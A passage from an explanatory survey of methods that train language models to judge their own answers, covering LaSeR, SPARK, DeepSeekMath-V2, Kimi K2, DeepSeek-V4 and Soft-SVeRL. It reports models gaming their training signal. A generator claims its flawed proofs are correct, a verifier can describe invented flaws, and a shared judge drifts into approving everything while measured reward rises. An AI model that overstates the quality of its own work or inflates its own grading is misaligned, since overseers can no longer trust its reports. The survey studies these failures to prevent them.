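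$$Z=(1-p)+p\,e^{1/\beta_v}.$$

For the Qwen models, Yang and colleagues use a marker that normally introduces an image. The probability $p$ that the reference model writes this marker after a finished answer is only about $e^{-23}$. They set $\beta_v=0.1$, so $p\,e^{1/\beta_v}$ is about $e^{-23}\times e^{10}=e^{-13}$, or two in a million, and $\log Z$ is practically zero.

Now take the verdict "correct". It earns 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, which is exactly the reward $r(x,y)$ that the answer gets from comparison with the known one. The equation therefore becomes

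$$r(x,y)\approx\beta_v\big[\log\pi_\theta(z_c\mid x,y)-c_{\mathrm{ref}}\big].$$

The constant $c_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model's log probability for the token, here −23. It hardly varies between answers, so the researchers measure it once on a small sample. The right-hand side is the model's score for its own answer, $r_s$.

This equation describes the model at the end of ideal training. To get there, LaSeR doesn't need to run reinforcement learning on verdicts. It adds a squared error to the ordinary training loss:

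$$\alpha\,\big[r_s(x,y)-r(x,y)\big]^2,\qquad \alpha=0.1.$$

The error is zero when the log probability of the special token is −13 for a right answer or −23 for a wrong one. In use, a score above 0.5, which corresponds to a log probability above −18, counts as a verdict of "correct". Training also weights the errors so that right and wrong answers count equally, however many there are of each.

Because the probabilities are tiny, the model almost never writes the token, so learning to judge hardly disturbs its writing. Yang and colleagues also tried the more familiar loss that pushes the probability of the true verdict towards 1, as GenRM does. This loss interfered with solving and clearly lowered the reward during training. Setting $\beta_v$ to 0.05 also hurt, because it raises the target probability for a right answer to about 5%.

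The score requires no extra computation during training, because the program already calculates token probabilities for every answer. When the model is in use, the score takes at most one more token. A written judgment can double the computation needed for each answer.

After a warm-up, the self-score also affects the generator. LaSeR calculates GRPO's weight for each answer once from the known-answer reward and once from the self-score, then combines the two in a ratio of nine to one.

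Yang and colleagues tested three starting models on mathematics. They measured judging with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy at judging its right answers and its accuracy at judging its wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores zero.

| | Solving: GRPO | Solving: LaSeR | Judging: GRPO | Judging: LaSeR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B | 30.8% | 32.8% | 51.0 | 72.5 |
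| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.8% | 42.7% | 49.2 | 79.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 45.0% | 45.5% | 38.8 | 77.6 |

Judging improves greatly, although the GRPO models had no practice at judging and had to write out their verdicts in response to a prompt. Solving improves only a little. When the researchers kept the judging loss but left the self-score out of the reward, accuracy was 32.4%, 41.1% and 45.4%, which for Qwen2.5-7B is slightly below plain GRPO.

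The LaSeR version of Qwen2.5-7B judged its own solutions about as well as a dedicated reward model ten times its size did (79.6 versus 80.0), but it had the advantage of training on exactly this kind of solution.

The method worked less well on general reasoning questions, where the reward came from a small verifier model with 1.5 billion parameters. The F1 score stayed between 65 and 70 during training. Adding the self-score to the reward made the generator worse, so the researchers left it out. They suspect that the verifier's errors made the training labels unreliable.

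### Practising judgment and nothing else

When a run trains both skills, any improvement could come from either one. Chen and colleagues separated them by training some models only to solve problems and others only to judge answers. They trained Qwen2.5 Instruct models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters for 1,000 GRPO steps on about 17,000 mathematics problems with known answers.

In the judging runs, the current model first attempts the problems, and a rule marks each attempt right or wrong by comparing it with the known answer. The researchers discard problems on which every attempt failed and select attempts from a variety of the remaining problems. Half the attempts in each batch are right and half are wrong. Without this balance, a model that solves 90% of its problems could earn 90% of the possible reward by approving everything. The model then reasons about an attempt and gives a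 verdict. It earns a reward if the verdict is correct, but none for solving the problem.

The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks, and the average length of a solution in tokens:

| Model size | Accuracy after practice at solving | Accuracy after practice at judging | Length after practice at solving | Length after practice at judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
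| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

On average, models trained to judge answers solved problems about as accurately as models given standard training, and their solutions were shorter. Some benchmarks showed large differences, however. On AIME 2025, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 18.1% after practice at solving and 11.7% after practice at judging. On AIME 2024, it scored 16.3% after practice at solving and 19.4% after practice at judging.

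Matching standard training may also have been easier than it sounds, because standard training may not have improved the models much on MATH. The main results don't include the untrained models, but a separate test includes the smallest one. With a majority vote over its answers, it scored 52.2% on MATH before training, 54.2% after practice at solving and 55.2% after practice at judging. For the largest model, Liu and colleagues measured 76.2% on MATH before training, more than either trained version scored in these experiments (70.9% and 74.7%), though the two teams may have sampled answers differently. On AMC, a harder competition, Liu and colleagues measured 50.0% for the untrained model, and both trained versions scored higher in these experiments.

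Other experiments support the finding that learning to judge helps a model solve problems. In SPARK's comparison, judging tasks alone raised the image model's average in mathematics from 49.1 to 53.7, close to the 55.2 from solving tasks. *LLaVA-Critic-R1* (2025) reports a similar result for a model trained by reinforcement learning only to choose the better of two answers about images. After training on about 40,000 preference examples, the model also wrote better answers itself. In *JudgeRLVR* (2026), a model practised judging before solving, which improved its accuracy in mathematics and reduced redundant reasoning.

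Chen and colleagues think judging practice teaches a model to notice mistakes in its own reasoning. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert errors into partial solutions to 1,545 problems and asked models to continue the solutions. The model with judging practice reached the right answer more often than the untrained model and the one with solving practice. Judging may also simply be practice at solving, as GenRM's written checks may be, since one way to check a solution is to solve the problem again.

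The researchers then combined the two kinds of practice in different ways:

| Average accuracy | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Both in every step | 21.1% | 28.5% | 37.2% |
| 400 steps of judging, then 600 of solving | 21.6% | 29.1% | 38.7% |
| Alternating phases | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |

Alternating between solving and judging worked best, but it scored only one to two and a half points higher than training on solving alone. For the 3-billion-parameter model, it did no better than training on judging alone. Training both skills in every step, which merges them most closely, made the 7-billion-parameter model worse on average.

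### Whether solving practice improves judgment

Transfer in the other direction is weaker and less predictable. Chen and colleagues had their models judge solutions written by a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B:

| Accuracy of verdicts | Before training | After practice at solving | After practice at judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.58% | 45.95% | 62.31% |
| 3 billion | 59.82% | 55.19% | 65.69% |
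| 7 billion | 64.46% | 68.84% | 69.50% |

They conclude that learning to solve does not improve judging. That fits the results for the two smaller models, but the largest model's judging improved almost as much from practice at solving as from practice at judging. Transfer from solving to judging may need a more capable model, though one result is weak evidence for this.

The LaSeR experiments suggest that whether learning to solve improves judging also depends on how much earlier training the model has had. Plain GRPO raised the judging score of Qwen2.5-7B, a base model that was poor at following any prompt, from 32.9 to 49.2. But it lowered the score of Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, from 43.3 to 38.8. Some of the apparent transfer from solving to judging may therefore come from the model learning to answer in the required form.

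*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared models trained in different subject areas. Models that solved more problems tended to be better at deciding whether a final answer was right (a correlation of 0.63), but worse at judging the reasoning that led to it (−0.53). It suggests that optimising for final answers can damage a model's ability to check each step. Training on tasks where a model must react to the results of its own actions over several rounds seemed to help with step-by-step judgment.

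*Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) measured two kinds of judging error separately in very small models, with 1 to 16 million parameters. After GRPO, one kind often became rarer while the other became more common. Overall accuracy can rise in this way without the model getting better at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

### Why the known answers matter

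A judge trained only on the generator's early answers becomes less reliable as the generator changes, just as a frozen reward model does. This is easy to avoid when the correct answers are known, because a rule can mark every new solution as soon as the generator writes it. If the judge approves a wrong solution, the next update corrects the judge on the kind of mistake the generator now makes.

| Method | What rewards an answer? | What corrects the judge? | Whose answers does it practise on? |
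|---|---|---|---|
| URPO | Known answers, or the model's own scores for open-ended requests | Existing rankings | Those in existing datasets |
| SPARK | Known answers | Known answers | The generator's current ones |
| LaSeR | Known answers, with a small contribution from the self-score | Known answers | The generator's current ones |
| Judging practice alone | Nothing | Known answers | The generator's current ones |

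URPO is the exception. It uses known answers to correct the model's solutions but not its judgments, and its rankings cover answers that other writers produced before the run began. Nothing outside the model checks the scores it gives its own open-ended answers. The rankings can keep the model's general judgment of quality stable, but they can't reveal a trick that the generator has just learned. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) found that a shared judge can grow more permissive towards the generator's answers, and therefore trains the judge on both examples with trusted labels and current answers.

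Labels based on known answers are also limited, because the rule checks only the final result. A solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning is labeled "correct", and the judge learns to approve it. This could be one reason better solvers were worse at judging reasoning in *To Mix or To Merge*.

### Merging, extra data and extra computation

A model that trains on both tasks usually sees more data, writes more text or goes through more updates than one that trains only on solving. Any of these could improve the model even if sharing weights between the tasks doesn't help. Some studies control for these differences more fully than others.

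Chen and colleagues use the same problems, known answers, batch size and number of steps for their solving and judging runs, so additional labels can't explain why the two reach similar accuracy. The version with 400 steps of judging and 600 of solving also has the same total number of steps as solving alone. Its accuracy was 1.4 points higher than with solving alone for the smallest model, 0.6 higher for the middle one and 0.2 lower for the largest. However, a judging step takes more computation than a solving step because it needs a set of attempted solutions and then a set of judgments about them. The researchers list this extra computation as a limitation.

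*Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization* (2026) reports the comparison that most closely controls for both data and computation. Qwen2-VL-7B was trained on the same data with plain GRPO and with ADPO, a version that also teaches the model to judge and took only about 10% more training time. Accuracy at solving was nearly the same for GRPO and ADPO, at 62.2% and 62.4% on one benchmark and 48.7% and 47.7% on another. When each model chose among 12 of its own answers to a task of locating objects in images, the ADPO model got 73.2% right and the GRPO model got 71.7%.

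LaSeR's results are similar. With the same data as GRPO and almost no extra computation, it makes the model a much better judge but only a slightly better solver. In both cases, merging the two tasks mainly adds a usable judge for little extra computation, and doesn't much improve the model's answers on a single attempt.

SPARK reports larger gains in solving than training on solving alone, using the same labelled problems, so new labels can't explain the difference. But extra training might, because every judging or correction task adds text and updates, and Liu and colleagues do not match the amount of training between the two methods. They also estimate that training with a separate reward model takes about twice as much GPU capacity as SPARK. Training only on solving with known answers doesn't need a reward model either, so that saving isn't due to merging.

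## DeepSeekMath-V2 and Kimi K2, released models that judge their own output

Checking a final answer against a known one can't reveal faulty reasoning, and many proof problems have no final answer to check. Programs such as Lean can check a proof with certainty, but only if it is written in the program's formal language. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and grades them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers often accept proofs with obvious logical errors. DeepSeek therefore trained a judge first and then a generator.

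### A verifier that learns from experts' scores

The researchers collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. A variant of DeepSeek's general model V3.2 wrote proofs for them. Its proofs tended to be short and full of errors, so the researchers had it revise them over several rounds. Mathematicians then scored a random sample on three levels:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof that justifies every step
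- 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or missing details
- 0 for a proof with fatal errors or serious gaps

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution. It describes any flaws it finds and then gives a score $s'$. If the experts' score is $s$, the verifier's reward is

$$R_{\text{format}}\cdot\big(1-|s'-s|\big),$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output has the required form and 0 otherwise. A verifier that gives full marks to a worthless proof earns nothing. As with GenRM, the labels come from outside the model, so leniency doesn't pay. Hedging pays a little, because a score of 0.5 always earns at least half the reward.

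### Checking whether the reported flaws exist

This reward depends only on the score, so the verifier could give a bad proof the right score, describe an error that isn't there, and still earn the full reward. Its criticism would then be useless to a generator trying to repair the proof.

Shao and colleagues' solution is a meta-verifier, which reads a verifier's analysis and decides whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. Mathematicians rated a set of analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the researchers trained the meta-verifier to reproduce those ratings. The meta-judge in Meta-Rewarding had no such labels to learn from. The researchers then continued training the verifier with a new reward,

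$$R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}}\cdot R_{\text{meta}},$$

where $R_{\text{score}}$ is the earlier $1-|s'-s|$ and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's rating. Because the terms multiply, a correct score that rests entirely on invented flaws now earns nothing.

The meta-verifier is instructed to check for falsely reported flaws but not for missed ones. It rates an analysis 0 if all the reported flaws are false and 0.5 if some are. If an analysis reports no flaws, the meta-verifier must accept that part of it, even when the proof contains an obvious error. Only the comparison with the experts' score therefore penalises a verifier for overlooking an error.

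On proofs held back from training, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier produced these ratings and had also supplied part of the training reward, so some of the increase may come from analyses that earn higher ratings from it without being better. Ratings by mathematicians would be stronger evidence. If the increase is real, the verifier learned to give more accurate reasons for its scores but did not get better at telling good proofs from bad ones.

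During the same training, the verifier also learned from the mathematicians' examples to rate analyses, so one model could already do both kinds of checking.

### A generator that overrated its own proofs

The researchers next trained a generator with the verifier's score as its reward. When they asked it to write and assess a proof in the same response, it tended to claim that the proof was correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. But it could improve a proof when it received outside criticism.

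Shao and colleagues give no error rate for this, but the observation is important because their generator starts training as a copy of the verifier. Evidently, a model that begins with a trained judge's weights can still judge its own work poorly.

There are at least two possible reasons. Training on the proof score alone gave the generator no reward for accurate assessment, so its judging skill may have faded. The problem may also be that the generator writes its proof and assessment in a single response. It judges the proof with its earlier reasoning still in view, including any step that misled it, while the verifier sees only the problem and the finished proof. Giving the generator its own proofs in a fresh verification prompt would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't include that test.

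The researchers' remedy was to reward honest self-assessment. The generator writes a proof $Y$ and then an analysis $Z$ in the verifier's format, ending with its own score $s'$. The verifier scores the proof as $s$ and also rates the analysis. The total reward is

$$R=R_{\text{format}}\cdot\big(0.76\,s+0.24\,R_Z\big),\qquad R_Z=\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\cdot R_{\text{meta}}(Z).$$

The following rewards assume that the analysis has the right format and receives the highest meta-verification rating:

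| Verifier's score for the proof | Reward if the generator claims a perfect proof | Reward if it gives the verifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

When the verifier has found a flaw in a proof, the generator always gets a higher reward for admitting the flaw than for hiding it. Proof quality still affects the reward more than honesty does. A nearly correct proof that is falsely claimed to be perfect receives 0.50, about twice as much as a failed proof with an honest assessment. The generator therefore can't do well by writing bad proofs and admitting their flaws. Its best strategy is to find and fix as many errors as it can before finalizing the proof.

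The reward treats the verifier's score as correct. Suppose the verifier misses a minor error and gives the proof a 1. A generator that reports the error and gives itself 0.5 gets a reward of at most 0.88, while one that claims the proof is perfect gets 1.00. This trains the generator to make the same mistakes as the verifier.

The generator's prompt also contains the full grading rubric. The prompt describes the worst possible response as a wrong solution accompanied by a claim that it is correct, and states that cheating will be penalized. The developers want the model to use this information about its reward function to aim deliberately for a high reward. This gives up one benefit of keeping the generator separate from the judge, which is that the generator never learns how its answers are graded.

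### How the roles end up in one model

Training alternates between the two skills, with GRPO as the algorithm for both:

1. The researchers train the verifier on labelled proofs.
2. They copy its weights to start the generator, and train the copy to write and assess proofs. The verifier supplies the rewards.
3. They combine both skills in one checkpoint by rejection fine-tuning, which means sampling many outputs, keeping the good ones and training a model to imitate them. The next verifier starts from this checkpoint.

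The generator and verifier thus share an origin but have separate weights while the generator trains. The verifier trains first in each round, so it appears to stay frozen while the generator trains. The verifier changes between rounds, as the judge does in Self-Rewarding Language Models, but it trains on labelled examples each time instead of improving only as a side effect.

This arrangement needs a second model only during training, because the final generator both writes and checks the proofs.

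### Labels without human graders

As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, and the verifier needs new labelled proofs that contain them. At first mathematicians supplied the labels, with several of the verifier's analyses in front of them to point out possible flaws. The researchers noticed that checking a reported flaw was easier than finding one, and that the model could do much of this checking. They built an automatic procedure:

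1. The verifier writes $n$ independent analyses of a proof.
2. For every analysis that reports flaws, the model makes $m$ meta-verification checks. The analysis counts as valid if a majority confirm its findings.
3. The procedure looks at the analyses with the lowest score. If at least $k$ of them are valid, the proof receives that score. If no analysis contains a confirmed flaw, the proof receives a 1. In the remaining cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

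Repetition helps because a verifier that usually misses a flaw may still find it sometimes. If each analysis finds it with probability $p$, and the analyses are independent, the chance that at least one of them does is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p=10\%$ and 32 independent analyses, the chance that at least one finds the flaw is about 97%. Meta-verification then separates real flaws from false alarms. Training on the resulting labels can teach the next verifier to find in one analysis flaws that previously took many.

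The same formula shows that the method fails when the verifier can't detect a certain kind of error, because $p$ is then zero and more analyses don't help. The procedure labels a proof with that error as perfect, and the next verifier learns to approve it.

In the last two rounds, automatic labelling replaced human annotation entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks, but they give no figure. These rounds still relied indirectly on human judgment, because the earlier verifiers and meta-verifier were trained on mathematicians' scores.

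### Competition results and their cost

DeepSeek's own verifier graded some of the tests, and people graded others. On 91 problems at the level of a Chinese national high-school competition, DeepSeekMath-V2 outscored GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five areas of mathematics. Each model wrote eight proofs per problem, and DeepSeek's final verifier analysed each proof eight times and graded it by majority vote. The comparison favours DeepSeekMath-V2 because it was trained to score well with verifiers of this kind and the other models were not.

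The verifier also graded proofs in a test of repeated self-correction on 31 problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) shortlist. The model wrote a proof, assessed it, and revised it up to seven times, stopping early if it gave the proof full marks. It made 32 attempts at each problem. More revisions led to higher average scores, and the proofs the model rated highest scored clearly higher than its average final proof. The model's self-assessments therefore agreed with the verifier's scores, as training had encouraged, but the two are closely related, so their agreement is weaker evidence of correctness than a mathematician's opinion.

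DeepSeekMath-V2 used a much larger search for the hardest competition problems. The model wrote 64 proofs of each problem and checked every proof 64 times. In each round, the search kept the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and paired each with eight of its analyses, preferring those that reported flaws. The model then wrote a revised proof for every pair, producing 512 new proofs a round. The search ended when a proof passed all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds. If every revised proof also received 64 checks, a problem that ran all 16 rounds required about 8,000 proofs and half a million checks.

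Mathematicians then graded the highest-scoring proofs:

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit on another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (North American undergraduates) | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the other | 118 of 120 points |

The first two scores reached gold-medal level, and the highest human score on the Putnam was 90. These results date from November 2025. On the easier half of the 60-problem IMO-ProofBench, the model beat the Google DeepMind system that had reached gold-medal level at the IMO, and it was competitive on the harder half. DeepSeek's own experts graded these answers, following the benchmark's guidelines.

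The competition results are also the best test of the merged judge. The mathematicians counted 20 of the 24 problems as fully solved, and for each of these the model's proof had passed all 64 of its own checks. On the other four, the model usually identified the real flaws in its proofs. This suggests that a model can judge its own proofs accurately at this level if it checks them enough times. The experiment doesn't show that merging made the judge more accurate, because the researchers didn't repeat the search with the separate verifier doing the checking.

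### Kimi K2's critic for tasks without a right answer

A short story or a piece of advice can't be checked the way a proof can. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek was already using V3's own judgments as feedback on open-ended requests like these, combining several verdicts by vote. V3 scored 87.0 on RewardBench with a single verdict and 89.6 with a vote of six. The best version of GPT-4o tested scored 86.7.

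The Chinese company Moonshot AI went further with Kimi K2, a model of about a trillion parameters released in July 2025. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning run that mixes tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, with open-ended ones. On the open-ended tasks, the reward comes from the model's own critique:

1. Before reinforcement learning, the developers fine-tune the model on public and in-house preference data, which gives it some initial skill as a judge.
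2. During the run, K2 writes several responses to a prompt. In the role of critic, K2 compares them in pairs against a set of rubrics and ranks them.
3. At the same time, K2 attempts tasks with checkable answers. The developers use these attempts and their results to keep updating the critic.

There are three types of rubric. Core rubrics express the basic values that Moonshot wants in an assistant. Prescriptive rubrics are meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the task well. Human annotators wrote the third type for particular kinds of instruction. The critic may weigh a rubric against what it has learned about good answers, unless the developers have made that rubric mandatory.

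Because the critic ranks responses against each other, it can't simply approve all of them. Like GRPO, the training algorithm also ignores any general rise in scores. For $K$ responses to a prompt, it minimises

$$\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[r(x,y_i)-\bar r(x)-\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\Big]^2,$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward for that prompt, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that wrote the responses, and $\tau$ controls how far the new model may move from it. The expression in brackets is zero when the logarithm equals $(r-\bar r)/\tau$, so training makes a response more likely if its reward is above average and less likely if it is below.

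As in URPO, a judge's bias towards long answers would still affect training. Moonshot limits this bias without relying on the critic, by setting a maximum length for each type of task and penalising responses that exceed it.

### Whether checkable tasks improve a judge of taste

The continuous updates, which draw on tasks such as mathematics and programming, are meant to stop the critic from falling behind the generator. They resemble SPARK's use of marked attempts, except that K2 also uses its own verdicts as rewards on tasks such as creative writing.

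The method depends on judging skill carrying over from checkable tasks to subjective ones. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* presents this transfer as a way to ground subjective judgments in objective results, but it does not compare critics with and without the updates. Evidence from smaller models is mixed. Judging skill carried over to other subjects in SPARK's image model, but URPO's judging hardly improved without preference data. Checkable tasks may help most when, as in K2, the critic has already learned from preferences. The critic can more easily learn from these tasks to notice a false statement in an essay than to notice that the essay is dull.

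K2's results are consistent with its critic being useful. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, its win rate was 85.0%, compared with 72.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 68.5% for Claude Opus 4. On the benchmark's hard prompts, its win rate was 54.5%, below Claude Opus 4's 59.7%. As of July 17, 2025, Chatbot Arena users ranked it fifth overall and first among open models. The self-critique reward may have contributed to K2's strength in writing, but so may its pretraining data or any other difference between K2 and its competitors.

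It is also not entirely clear how closely Moonshot merged the two roles. The company wrote on its Kimi website that the model acts as its own critic, which suggests shared weights. The technical report refers to a "K2 actor" and a "K2 critic" and describes updates to the critic model, which would also fit two copies of K2 trained side by side. In either case, the critic is updated during training. But if the copies are separate, practice at judging can't directly improve the generator's writing, and the generator's updates can't change the critic's standards.

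Moonshot kept specialised judges for other parts of the reward. A separate model looks for factual claims that the context doesn't support, and its scores are used to reward faithful answers. For complex instructions, another check looks for responses that falsely claim to have met a requirement. Programming tasks use executable tests. Moonshot relied on the model's self-critique mainly where it had no more objective check.

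### From Kimi K2 to DeepSeek-V4

Moonshot extended the approach in its next major model. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes using generative reward models, which are judges that write out their evaluations, for chat, coding, search and other agent tasks. They supplement automatic checks of the result by assessing qualities such as helpfulness, appropriate detail and the appearance of the output. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics so that the generator can't adapt to a single set of preferences.

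The report presents these judges as a continuation of K2's self-critique, but it doesn't state that K2.5 judges itself. It names the judge in only one case, a set of visual puzzles. That judge is the older Kimi K2, a separate model from the same family.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), published in April, is more explicit. It introduced two models, with 1.6 trillion and 284 billion parameters. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek replaced reward models that output a single number with a generative reward model. It writes that "the actor network natively functions as" this reward model, and that reinforcement learning trains the network's judging and answering together. Only five months earlier, DeepSeek had trained DeepSeekMath-V2's generator against a separate copy of the verifier.

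The developers argue that a model judging its own output can apply its full reasoning ability and therefore needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. They describe its scores as highly robust but give no measurements to support this. Rubrics guide the judgments, so people still influence what the model rewards, although they label far fewer examples than in the usual RLHF pipeline.

Self-judging also shaped the released V4 models only indirectly. As *DeepSeek V4* explains, the developers first trained specialists in different subjects, using reinforcement learning with this kind of judge where tasks were hard to verify. They then trained a single student to imitate more than ten of these specialists. The student writes its own responses, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards those of the specialists. If $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$ and $w_i$ its weight, the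 loss is

$$\sum_i w_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}\big),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the specialist's. This stage uses no judge's score, but the student can still inherit a specialist's bad habits. If a specialist learned to write in a way that its own judgments overrated, the student learns to write that way too, without ever having judged the result.

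## Soft-SVeRL and how a shared judge becomes too lenient

DeepSeek used self-judging to train V4 on tasks that are hard to verify, so it is also hard to tell whether the judge stayed accurate. *Soft-SVeRL*, published in May 2026 by Saurabh Dash and colleagues at the AI company Cohere, studies self-judging on a task where exact rules can be used to distinguish better answers from more lenient grading.

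### Turning an instruction into a checklist

The task is to follow instructions that contain several explicit requirements. One example asks for exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel". Before training, DeepSeek-R1 turns every prompt into a list of yes-or-no questions. Here they ask whether the response has exactly three bullet points, whether each is about Paris, and whether the response avoids the word. Most lists contain five to eight questions. During training, the judge sees the instruction, a response and one question at a time. If $v_k$ is 1 when the judge answers "yes" to question $k$ and 0 otherwise, the reward for a list of $K$ questions is

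$$r(x,y)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}v_k.$$

A response with three bullet points about Paris that uses the word "travel" should get 2/3, where an all-or-nothing judge would give it 0.

The training set has about 56,000 prompts. Their requirements belong to 25 types that a program can check exactly, such as length, keywords and formatting. IFEval, a test with 541 prompts, uses the same types. The researchers could therefore train on a language model's verdicts and use the exact checks only to measure how well the generator actually followed instructions. They started from a version of Cohere's 7-billion-parameter Command R7B that scored 73.9% on IFEval.

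Checklists help mainly when the judge is unreliable. If the judge's errors on different questions are independent, the variance of the average over $K$ questions is at most $1/(4K)$, so longer lists give steadier rewards. Single requirements are also easier to judge. When GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, judged responses whole, it approved only 47.7% of those that met all the rules. When it judged requirements one by one, it recognised 87.3% of those that were met, but wrongly approved 28.3% of those that were not. It still worked well as a frozen judge, raising the generator to 84.2%. This suggests that a fairly lenient judge can be useful as long as it approves good work more often than bad.

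### Accuracy falls while reward rises

The first self-judging run had no safeguards. The same weights generated and judged the responses, so every update also changed the judge. IFEval accuracy fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps while the measured reward rose. The researchers attribute this to always-yes collapse, in which the judge approves nearly everything.

A lenient judge probably harms the generator before all the scores become identical. Once every response gets the same score, GRPO makes no update, so learning stops but isn't undone. But suppose seven responses in a group of eight get full marks and one misses a single requirement. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the odd response gets a weight of −2.65 and the others get +0.38, however small the difference in score. As "no" verdicts become rare, each one counts for more, and if most of them are accidental, the generator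 is learning from noise.

### Two ways to raise the same reward

For one prompt, the average reward is the sum over possible answers of each answer's probability times its score:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r_\theta(x,y).$$

The subscript on $r_\theta$ shows that the score now depends on the same weights as the answer. By the product rule, the gradient has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]}_{\text{better answers}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)\big]}_{\text{a more generous judge}}.$$

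The answer term is the ordinary reinforcement learning update. The judge term points toward weights that give higher scores to the answers the model already writes. It is zero when the judge is frozen, because changing the generator's weights then can't change an answer's score. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011) includes the same extra term for any reward that depends on the trained parameters, and traces the underlying method to the 1960s.

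A small example shows why the judge term is dangerous. Let $g$ be the share of answers that are good, $a$ the judge's approval rate for good answers and $b$ its approval rate for bad ones. The average reward is

$$J=g\,a+(1-g)\,b.$$

| | Good answers | Approval of good answers | Approval of bad answers | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 90% | 50% | 0.70 |
| Better answers | 75% | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
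| A more lenient judge | 50% | 90% | 70% | 0.80 |
| Perfect answers | 100% | 90% | 50% | 0.90 |
| A judge that always says yes | 50% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

Making half of the bad answers good raises the reward to 0.80, but so does approving more of the bad answers. We can't tell from the reward alone which has happened. Leniency can also raise the reward further than better answers can, because perfect answers get a reward of only 0.90 with this judge, while approving everything gives 1.00.

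The incentive to write better answers weakens as the judge becomes more lenient. At the start, raising the share of good answers by one percentage point adds $a-b=0.4$ points to the reward, while raising the approval rate for bad answers by one point adds $1-g=0.5$. Once the judge approves 70% of bad answers, raising the share of good answers by another point adds only 0.2. If the judge approves good and bad answers equally often, writing better answers doesn't increase the reward.

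### Whether training pushes on the judge directly

*Soft-SVeRL* names this coupling as a cause of the collapse, but its published algorithm doesn't contain the judge term. The judge writes several verdicts. The training program converts each one to 0 or 1, averages them and compares the average with a threshold. The result is a plain number, and no gradient can pass back through these steps to the judge.

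A program could still include the judge term, because a verdict is also text that the model samples. If $z$ is a verdict, and $d(z)$ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the gradient of the judge's approval rate on one question $c$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[d(z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x,y,c)\big].$$

Training on this term would reward the judge for every "yes", however bad the response. The published algorithm trains on the judge's verdicts only by rewarding those that match a label and penalising some "yes" verdicts.

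The run that collapsed is harder to classify. The paper describes it as joint optimisation of generator and verifier on the verifier's own reward, which could mean that "yes" verdicts earned a reward or only that both roles used the same changing weights. An appendix does take the derivative of the judge's approval rate, but only in an idealised derivation of one of the safeguards.

The distinction matters less than it may seem, because a shared judge can drift even when the program treats every score as a constant. Suppose an update that is meant only for the generator changes the weights by $\Delta\theta$. The judge's score for any answer then changes by about

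$$\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)\cdot\Delta\theta.$$

This product is exactly zero with separate weights, but with shared weights it could be zero only by coincidence. The update isn't designed to make the judge worse, but it includes no safeguard to prevent that.

Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, measured this side effect in models that both create images and answer questions about them. Their model, Scale-RAE, generates images for a prompt and then acts as the judge. The reward is the strength of its "Yes" when asked whether an image matches the prompt, and the program treats that reward as a constant. The two versions of the training differ only in the judge's weights, which are the ones being trained in one version and the original ones in the other.

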